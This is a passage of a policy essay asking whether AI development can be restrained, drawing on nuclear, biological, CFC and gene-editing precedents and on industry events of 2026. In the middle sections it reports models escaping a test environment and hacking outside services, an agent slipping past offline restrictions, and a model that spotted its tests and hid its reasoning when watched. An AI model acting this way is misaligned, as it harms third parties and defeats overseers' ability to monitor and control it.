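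If American pressure and inspectors kept the number of nuclear states down, a similar effort might work for AI. But if Hymans is right, the nuclear case is a poor guide to a technology that almost every government wants. The evidence seems to support each explanation in part. West Germany and Taiwan needed persuading, while the president of Belarus, a nuclear physicist, thought the weapons left on his territory after the Soviet collapse were immoral and unnecessary.

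The restraint may also be weakening. Anderson and colleagues argue that the United States has lost some of the power, domestic agreement and legitimacy on which its policy relied. When it negotiated a nuclear cooperation deal with Vietnam in 2014, it wanted a binding promise not to enrich uranium but had to accept a non-binding one, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. The fatalist expects this kind of competition to defeat AI safety rules. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* reports that in May 2026 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without agreement for the third time in a row. The conference's president called the failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The last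 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired that February. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its partial success over more than fifty years does not guarantee that it will keep working.

### Technologies that people left alone

Governments and investors have abandoned or neglected many other technologies, for various reasons. The United States dropped nuclear-powered aircraft because of their risks and costs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries,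 largely because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Historians probably undercount cases of restraint. Weapons that armies used are well known, while a cancelled project may leave only a footnote or a secret file. People also tend to decide afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked, so they don't count it as restraint. Sometimes they are right, and those cases are weak evidence about AI, which clearly does work. However, people who collect examples of restraint are not usually looking for failures, which biases their lists in the other direction. Like the lists of duplicated inventions, a list of abandoned technologies can show that restraint happens but not how often.

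Katja Grace of AI Impacts has looked for technologies that seem to have been valuable but that people held back out of concern about safety or ethics. These cases should trouble a fatalist most. Her list includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She says she is guessing at their economic value rather than measuring it, and some entries are more convincing than others. Fracking is one of the weaker examples, because it has flourished in the United States while other countries banned it.

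Grace also doubts that economic pressure, even unopposed, is as strong as people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. However, that delay came from neglect, and AI is not being neglected now.

She is more persuasive in her suspicion that people who worry about AI treat any force, however small, as if it were unlimited. They count a delay that cannot last for ever as no delay, and call a rule worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. Much of the fatalist's case has this form, but past restraint has mostly consisted of partial rules that lasted for a while.

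### Four restraints and how they ended

The most successful attempt restrained the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar compounds in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited production, and they later tightened the limits into a phase-out. Every country has since ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

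The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. It also had an unusual advantage in enforcement, because violations can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down.

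Countries have now eliminated more than 99% of controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, but the damage is taking much longer to repair. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that an unusually strong polar vortex enlarged the hole over Antarctica that year, but that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if these chemicals were still at their peak. Researchers expect it to recover by the 2070s.

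Restraint of biological weapons went much worse. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 governments opened for signature a convention that bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but they gave it no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed, then expanded its programme through a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people.

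In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the programme violated, remains in force but has no inspectors, and the United States still accuses Russia of breaking it.

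The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical case for the fatalist. The Soviet Union broke the ban almost from the start and hid the evidence for well over a decade. The case is weaker evidence that a treaty with inspections would fail, because the convention gave nobody the right to inspect. Laboratories that grow bacteria are also far easier to disguise than a data centre with thousands of advanced chips. But secret work on better algorithms would be closer to the Soviet institutes than to a data centre in how easily it could be hidden.

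Scientists supplied much of the restraint on heritable gene editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA so that the resulting person can pass the change on. They had a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions, and then resumed the work. No worldwide treaty forbids heritable editing, but many countries do, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications to try it.

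In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a specific crime. A Russian biologist who hoped to do something similar met resistance from his own government. Grace finds it notable that so many countries hold back without any explicit agreement, even though editing might make their people more competitive. Mechanize's founders would answer that the advantage takes a generation to appear, and that is a good reason to expect AI to be harder to restrain. The restraint on embryo editing is not secure either, since American start-ups were raising money for research on edited embryos in 2025.

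A less familiar case is the vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that causes sore throats and can lead to rheumatic fever and fatal heart disease. In a small American trial in the 1960s, three of 21 vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever. The Food and Drug Administration then banned human trials of the vaccine from the 1970s to the 2000s. The agency could enforce the ban without a treaty because companies need its approval to sell a vaccine in the United States, and few will develop one they cannot sell there.

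The FDA withdrew the ban, but two decades later there was still no approved vaccine. Grace notes that the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. If a vaccine would have prevented a tenth of those deaths and the ban delayed it by ten years, the ban led to half a million deaths. So a regulator can hold back a valuable technology for decades on thin evidence, and do great harm. The case is not a strong test of commercial pressure, however, since most of the victims live in poor countries and could not have paid much for a vaccine.

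### How AI differs

A fatalist can accept all this history and reply that AI is different, most obviously because it is enormously profitable. Refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals and keep selling refrigerators, but nobody has a substitute for superintelligence. AI companies also earn money from each model on the way to the next, whereas a government that cancelled a nuclear-powered aircraft halfway through gave up a distant and doubtful reward.

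Critics have two answers to the objection that advanced AI is too profitable to give up. The first is that it would not profit its builders. *On Inevitability* argues that people would not receive the profits of superintelligence, because they would soon lose control of the economy that produced those profits. Grace similarly argues that an AI that would ruin whoever built it is at least as useless as any other machine that nobody wants. This answer depends on builders believing in the danger. The second answer is that societies do give up valuable things. *On Inevitability* cites nuclear power, which it calls "effectively illegal everywhere". That is an exaggeration, since Anderson and colleagues count 33 foreign-built reactors begun since 2000, but many countries have chosen to build far fewer reactors than they could. The profit objection still has force against a ban on all advanced AI,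 but less against a limit that lets companies keep selling the models they already have.

AI is also general-purpose. A ban on anthrax bombs takes nothing away from hospitals, but a model that finds flaws in a company's software can help the company fix them or help a thief exploit them. Nuclear technology posed a similar problem, because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Governments chose to inspect nuclear power rather than ban it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that a civil programme now makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly, because a country with reactors has more to lose.

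AI companies that depend on foreign chips and customers might likewise have more to lose by cheating. But nobody can measure how dangerous a model is as well as inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium. Limits on training compute are a crude substitute.

AI is partly software, which people can copy at almost no cost, but critics of the fatalist argument point to the chips it also needs, which governments could control much as they control uranium and plutonium. There is also a precedent for holding back knowledge. During the Second World War, Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged for journals to withhold nuclear research that might have helped Germany. That secrecy involved a small group of scientists with a common enemy, and it had to last only a few years. The nuclear precedents are little help once somebody has published a dangerous model's weights, because people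 can't copy a stolen warhead the way they can copy weights. The critics' answer works only if governments act before then.

Finally, people dispute whether AI is dangerous. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima before governments negotiated treaties on nuclear weapons, and no comparable AI disaster has occurred. But governments have often acted before the evidence was complete. They adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the hole over Antarctica. The FDA stopped the streptococcus trials because of three sick children. Regulators already require aircraft manufacturers and drug companies to show that their products are safe. However, governments have rarely imposed such a rule on an industry that their own military and economic strategists regard as essential, against the wishes of its most powerful companies. The fatalist's doubts on this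 point seem reasonable, though they concern whether governments will act, not whether acting would work.

Many critics also worry that the world might not survive even one violation of a ban on superintelligence. Every major restraint described above was violated. North Korea built nuclear weapons, Soviet scientists grew anthrax, factories made banned CFCs, and He Jiankui edited human embryos. The world could tolerate these violations because none of them was fatal to everyone.

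Countries broke some weapons treaties much sooner than others. North Korea is the only country to have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, left it and tested a bomb. Its first test came in 2006, thirty-six years after the treaty took effect, though inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium as early as 1992. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons convention, which had no inspectors, from the start. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the nuclear treaty, so a limit on AI that left out a few capable countries could fail within years even if its members complied.

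## How companies and governments have acted under competitive pressure

AI developers now have a short record of restraint of their own, most of it from 2026. If competition always defeats restraint, we would expect companies to talk about caution but abandon it when it loses them customers, and governments to decline to force them. Statements are weak evidence for or against this view, because a company can promise caution without giving anything up. Delaying a product is stronger evidence because it requires a sacrifice, and a binding rule is the strongest because it also restrains companies that disagree with it.

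### Promises that depended on rivals

In 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Rodriguez (2026) cites this change while hosting an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about slowing down AI.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. Coinlive reports that Anthropic has removed the policy's commitment to pause training until those safeguards were fully in place. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that a promise by one company to stop is meaningless if its competitors continue. The policy still requires extra safeguards when models reach certain thresholds.

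These changes are some of the fatalist's best evidence. Anthropic talks about safety more than any other developer, and Kaplan's explanation is nearly identical to the fatalist's premise that when one company abstains, another takes its place. But both companies were backing away from promises to act alone. A rule that held every developer to the same standard would remove the reason they gave, so the changes are stronger evidence of the limits of self-restraint than of policy.

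### Pauses and delays

Both companies have also held something back at their own expense. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and let only selected organisations use it, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. For about two months, the company had given up most of the sales it could have made from its best model, and some defenders had got a head start.

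OpenAI paused some training after an accident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and the run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September.

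OpenAI says the new security work brought great cost and delays. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. If a developer monitored everything it ran, a fixed budget would cover about 17% less work. Algorithmic progress would make up that loss in about two months if compute requirements halve every eight months, and in about two weeks if they halve every two months. A rival that did no monitoring would therefore gain a modest lead of about two weeks to two months.

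The pause was also only partial, because smaller training runs and work on customers' products continued. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the delay would affect later ones. Some people online suspected that the pause was a marketing exercise, or a respectable excuse for a training run that was going badly, but outsiders could not confirm either suspicion. OpenAI was, however, in a poor position to waste time, because its investors were complaining and its revenue for the quarter to June was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic.

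OpenAI then released Astra. Rodriguez says the outside testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe.

OpenAI's second pause came within weeks. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in its restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the automatic cut-off failed and that staff shut the test down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all internal tool use by those models, until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) adds that ChatGPT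 kept running as usual. After similar but milder incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused training it considered non-essential.

OpenAI stopped work twice in three months while its rivals continued, though no law required it to. If the fatalist predicts that no leading company will do this, the prediction is wrong. But OpenAI was repairing failures that had already happened, and it paused for weeks rather than years. The New York Times reported in September that the company's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the July hacks. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that acts when a danger embarrasses it. Acting that late offers little protection if the first serious failure could be too severe to recover from.

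Pausing alone may also set a company back further in future. Rodriguez argues that a month's pause now sets a company back about a month, but that it could set it back several once a rival's AI can do all the work of AI research. There are already signs of this. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If Anthropic continued at that rate, a company that paused for a month would fall behind by what used to be about two months' progress.

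### The employees' letter

On 28 July, between the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's announcement, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did two of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. By early August Willison, a software developer who follows the industry, put the number of signatories at 1,324.

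The letter's signatories wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi, who admired the letter, thought this was one reason so many people could sign it.

The signatories gave up very little by signing the letter, and they all kept building AI. But the letter is useful evidence about what they want, because people who only wanted to win would not ask for a slowdown that also applied to them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow and that no company could risk slowing down alone. If most developers would hold back provided the others did, they are in a stag hunt, and they still need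 a way to verify that the others are holding back.

### Amodei changes his mind about speed

In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay about the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling the period ahead a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", though he also wanted quick action to prevent the worst. By September he had decided that the speed of AI development should be controlled too.

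The second essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), came out on 12 September, a few days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The essay gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face hack, which worried Amodei because a more capable group of agents that behaved equally badly could do catastrophic damage. He thought that in 6–12 months such a group might be able to take over machines across the whole internet.

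He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

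Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

An accident and a few months of fast progress changed the mind of Amodei, one of the most important people in the race, although fatalists expect no evidence to change minds in time. But in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he still thought stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

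### The replies

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. The next day he said the work did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects his posts and several others. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called Amodei's direction correct and recommended his own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control AI, and announced a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models.

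After Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. He agreed with Amodei less than it seems, because Amodei's main fear was of AI that speeds up research inside the company that makes it, and a company can still use a model there while keeping it from customers.

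Altman said that the pacing he had agreed to did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but be slower than it otherwise could be. Outsiders would find this promise hard to check, since nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have gone without it. Evaluators with real access might be able to check it, which makes the first of Amodei's steps more valuable than it looks.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued that the AI industry doesn't need to slow down together because companies already have a strong reason to align their models: customers don't want agents that disobey them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking other companies to wait. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that a company should pause if it finds a product unsafe, but that otherwise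 companies should "run as fast as they can".

The costly delay to Muse partly supports Zuckerberg. A product that lets down the person paying for it does lose customers, but market pressure does much less to protect other people. Hugging Face hadn't asked OpenAI's agents to do anything, and a criminal might pay extra for an agent that attacks strangers. Customers also can't avoid a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

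David Sacks, who had been President Trump's chief adviser on AI until March and still advised him, replied, "Go ahead." He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier, so the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes his statement at length. He thought trading some power for reliability was good business, because a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous claims for compensation. He said the two companies would be holding the public to ransom if they made their preferred regulations a condition of slowing down.

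Sacks is right that two leading companies could do a great deal by themselves. But two days later he told CBS News that if American companies paused all development, China would "race ahead". The two remarks are compatible if he meant that the leaders could slow a little without falling behind, but could not stop. Even then, he did not say in either remark what happens when their lead runs out.

Liability also has a limit as a deterrent. Strict liability rules that cover AI products start in the European Union on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). These binding rules give developers a reason to prevent ordinary harm, but a company can't lose more than it is worth, and nobody can sue after human extinction.

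### An agreement that may be illegal

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. His worry about the law proved reasonable within a week, when people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors, as reported in the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

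Whatever the court decides, the suit makes cooperation riskier and gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to tell its chief executive to keep quiet. The fatalist can point to a law that pushes companies to compete when they might prefer to hold back together. But governments can change that law, or require the slowdown themselves so that no private agreement is necessary. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators about what companies may do.

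### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics of Amodei's plan think it would benefit the companies already ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, said those companies were asking to bend competition law and dictate terms to everyone else, and called them "a cartel by any other name". The investor Michael Burry, quoted by Asianet Newsable, said competitors were catching up and a slowdown would protect incumbents. He added that talk of dangerous AI was useful hype for companies about to sell shares. Huang had earlier accused AI companies of creating alarm about security to sell security products.

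The timing gives these suspicions some support. Anthropic was preparing its share offering, and its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI postponed its offering until it could make confident decisions about safety, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors meanwhile, so the postponement may not have hurt it much.

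One way to test the charge is to ask whom each proposal would restrain. If governments required every company to have permanent teams of evaluators, the rule could protect incumbents, because a rich company can bear the fixed expense more easily than a new one. A limit on how fast AI may improve itself would restrain the leaders first, because hardly anyone else has AI that can do this. Amodei proposed both measures, and he also supports tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and on rivals copying American models. Those limits would help his company commercially whether or not they make anyone safer.

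The sceptics' case supports critics of these particular companies more than it supports the fatalist. If the leading developers would profit from slowing down, then competition does not force them to race, and a slowdown is easier to arrange than the fatalist believes. Self-interested supporters have helped to pass many useful laws. The danger is that the developers will write a slowdown law that burdens their competitors without restricting their own most dangerous work.

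### What the White House did instead

President Trump refused on the Sunday after Amodei's essay. He accepted that some guardrails might be necessary but said critics were describing things that "won't happen", and that the United States had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who believes that will see little point in going slow, whatever others do. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* adds that Trump considered the industry already sufficiently regulated.

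On 29 September Trump brought the companies to the White House to sign an accord on "super intelligence", which he described as morally binding. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president. Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems.

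Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the accord as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". No one can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or standard testing method, so each company can choose ones that suit it. The accord does not limit the pace of development. Amodei called it a start, and the text says the government may later turn its commitments into law.

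The same administration had already shown that it could act much more forcefully. In the summer it restricted the release of several frontier models, with few published rules. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. The government had imposed a binding restriction on a leading developer in the middle of a race. The controls covered only who could use those two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train new ones. Still, the suspension makes it hard to maintain that the American government can't restrain these companies.

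### Did anyone slow down?

Some of the promises led to action. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also said the company had taken first steps towards voluntarily following the law he now wanted. That law would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

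Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released new models in November, two months after their leaders had endorsed a slower pace. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, ahead of the earlier trend, according to the organisation's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later. On 18 November Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

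This doesn't prove that the companies broke their word. Developers had probably started most of this work before September, and Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast. The companies may also have held back something that outsiders can't see. But what they released shows no large effect of the endorsements on the pace of AI in the autumn of 2026, and fatalists can fairly point this out.

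METR's November assessment shows how competition can hinder even outside checks on AI companies. Anthropic let METR use internal data, which is more than most companies would do. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. That reason may well be sound, but the redaction leaves the public relying on a summary, which will not give a rival the reassurance it wants before slowing down. An inspector who reported to a regulator instead of the public would avoid much of this problem, but so far companies choose whom to admit.

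### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have talked to each other about AI risks more than their speeches at home suggest. In May Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed working together on AI guardrails in areas such as biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026). During Xi's state visit in September they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In Shenzhen in November they reached a further understanding on military decisions and "joint guardrails".

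A hotline is cheap and could be valuable. An American model that escaped and broke into Chinese computers would look much like an American attack, and a quick, credible explanation might prevent retaliation. Regular contact could also build some of the trust that a larger agreement would need. None of these steps limits how powerful either country may make its AI. An understanding about military decisions covers how armies use AI, so countries can honor it while racing as fast as before.

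Amodei has ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both countries test models before release. An even harder one would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He argues that if both sides went from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", each would lose little strategic advantage and both would be much safer, just as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

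His argument is plausible when the two sides are level, but less so when one is trying to catch up. He wants the United States to keep its lead and its chip controls while asking China to cooperate. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw his essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement in any case, but this hasn't been tested, because the United States has not offered China a limit that would apply equally to both countries.

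### A ban in Congress

The only proposal here for a full legal prohibition is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the field. Reason argues that the list of precursors is so broad that it covers systems people already use.

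The bill has not become law, and Trump could veto it even if Congress passed it. Sanders was still campaigning in early December, when he called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. By then Casar had named a narrower measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Casar is an ally of Sanders, a socialist, but his position is surprisingly close to that of Amodei, who heads a company worth perhaps $2 trillion and wants a legal speed limit on the same activity. They would disagree about how strict the limit should be. Only a few companies can build such AI at present, so a law restricting it would be easier to enforce than a ban on everything that might lead to superintelligence.

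### What each side can fairly claim

The fatalist is right that voluntary restraint has been weak. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop because its rivals had made no such promise, and the pauses lasted only weeks. Almost every leading executive agreed to go slower, but the models released afterward showed no sign of a slowdown, and the US president refused to require it. The events of 2026 are a reason to be less confident that the companies will solve the problem by themselves.

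Critics can claim that competition has not made restraint impossible. Developers stopped valuable work while their rivals continued, more than a thousand employees of AI developers asked for a way to slow development, and an accident that killed nobody changed an influential chief executive's mind about how fast to proceed. The government also took two leading models off the market for weeks.

Nobody has tried a binding limit on how capable a model developers may train, or how quickly. The events of 2025 and 2026 are therefore fairly good evidence about what companies do without such a limit and how reluctant the current American government is to impose one, but poor evidence about whether it would work. A fatalist who cites these events has to argue that the reluctance will outlast this president and any worse accident. That is a much bolder forecast than saying companies will keep competing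 until someone stops them.

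## Is action pointless if catastrophe is likely?

Someone who expects governments to do too little about AI may conclude that trying to persuade them is pointless. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reasoning for more than two thousand years.

### The Idle Argument

Cicero gives the ancient version of the fatalist argument in *On Fate*, which The Logic Museum publishes in Latin and English. According to the argument, if you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is pointless. Philosophers named this the Idle Argument because anyone who followed it would never do anything.

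The Stoic Chrysippus, who believed in fate himself, replied that some fated events depend on others. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman". If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also be fated to have an opponent. A patient may likewise be fated to recover because he calls the doctor, in which case the call is fated too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply seems exactly right.

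The same reply applies to policy. Suppose the laws of physics have already settled everything that will happen, including how each senator will vote. Only one future is possible, but it may be a future in which a treaty prevents a catastrophe that would have happened without it. Determinism implies that the chance of catastrophe under the policy governments actually adopt is either 0 or 1. Fatalism requires the chance to be 1 under every policy they might have adopted, which does not follow from determinism.

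Chrysippus allowed that some facts are simple. His example was that Socrates would die on a certain day whatever he did. An AI fatalist can say that the catastrophe is like Socrates' death, but then he needs evidence, beyond the idea of fate itself, that treaties, regulators and safety research would all leave the outcome unchanged.

Another ancient philosopher, Carneades, objected to Chrysippus that if earlier causes bring everything about, nothing is in our power, yet some things plainly are. His argument concerns whether people choose freely, which philosophers still dispute, not whether their choices have effects. A law restrains a company just as well if the government could not have avoided passing it.

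The Idle Argument can also be made without mentioning fate. Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, says that a version was very popular in London during the bombing. In this version, either a bomb is going to kill you tonight or it isn't. If it is, the shelter won't save you, and if it isn't, you don't need the shelter. The same reasoning, with superintelligence in place of the bomb and a treaty in place of the shelter, gives an argument for ignoring AI policy.

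Dummett finds the mistake in the second half of the argument. Suppose you are going to survive the raid. In a weak sense of "if", it follows that you will survive even if you stay at home. But it can also be true that you will be killed if you stay at home. In this weak sense, the two statements are compatible, provided that you go to the shelter. So your survival does not show that the shelter is useless, because the shelter may be the reason you survive.

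Suppose ten in every thousand people who stay at home die in a raid, but only two in every thousand who go to a shelter. If the shelters never kill anyone who would have survived at home, then of a thousand people who use them, 990 would have survived at home too, two die as they would have at home, and eight survive only because they went. The argument leaves out those eight, and since nobody knows beforehand who they will be, all thousand have a reason to go.

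### When a small chance is worth taking

A more careful pessimist argues from probability rather than logic. She says that very probably nobody can change the outcome, and that so small a chance of helping isn't worth the effort. She may be right, depending on how small the chance is, how much good it would do, and how much effort it would take.

Let *f* be the probability that the outcome is fixed, so that a particular policy would make no difference. Let *d* be the amount by which the policy cuts the risk if the outcome is not fixed. The expected reduction in risk is

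(1 − *f*)*d*

If *f* is 90% and *d* is 5 percentage points, the policy cuts the risk by half a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, even this small reduction saves 40 million lives on average, not counting anyone born later.

Now suppose the policy delays AI by a year, and that six million people die because new medicines arrive late. (That is a tenth of the roughly 60 million who die each year.) The policy is still worth having, by a factor of nearly seven. But if AI would have saved all 60 million, the policy costs more lives than it saves. More generally, if the catastrophe would kill *N* people and the policy costs *C* lives, it is worth having when

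(1 − *f*)*dN* > *C*, or *f* < 1 − *C*/(*dN*)

With the lower cost, the policy is worthwhile unless the pessimist is more than 98.5% sure that the outcome is fixed. With the higher cost, the limit is 85%, and someone who puts *f* at 90% should oppose the policy. (This is a little unfair to delay, since if catastrophe is coming anyway, most people would rather it came later.)

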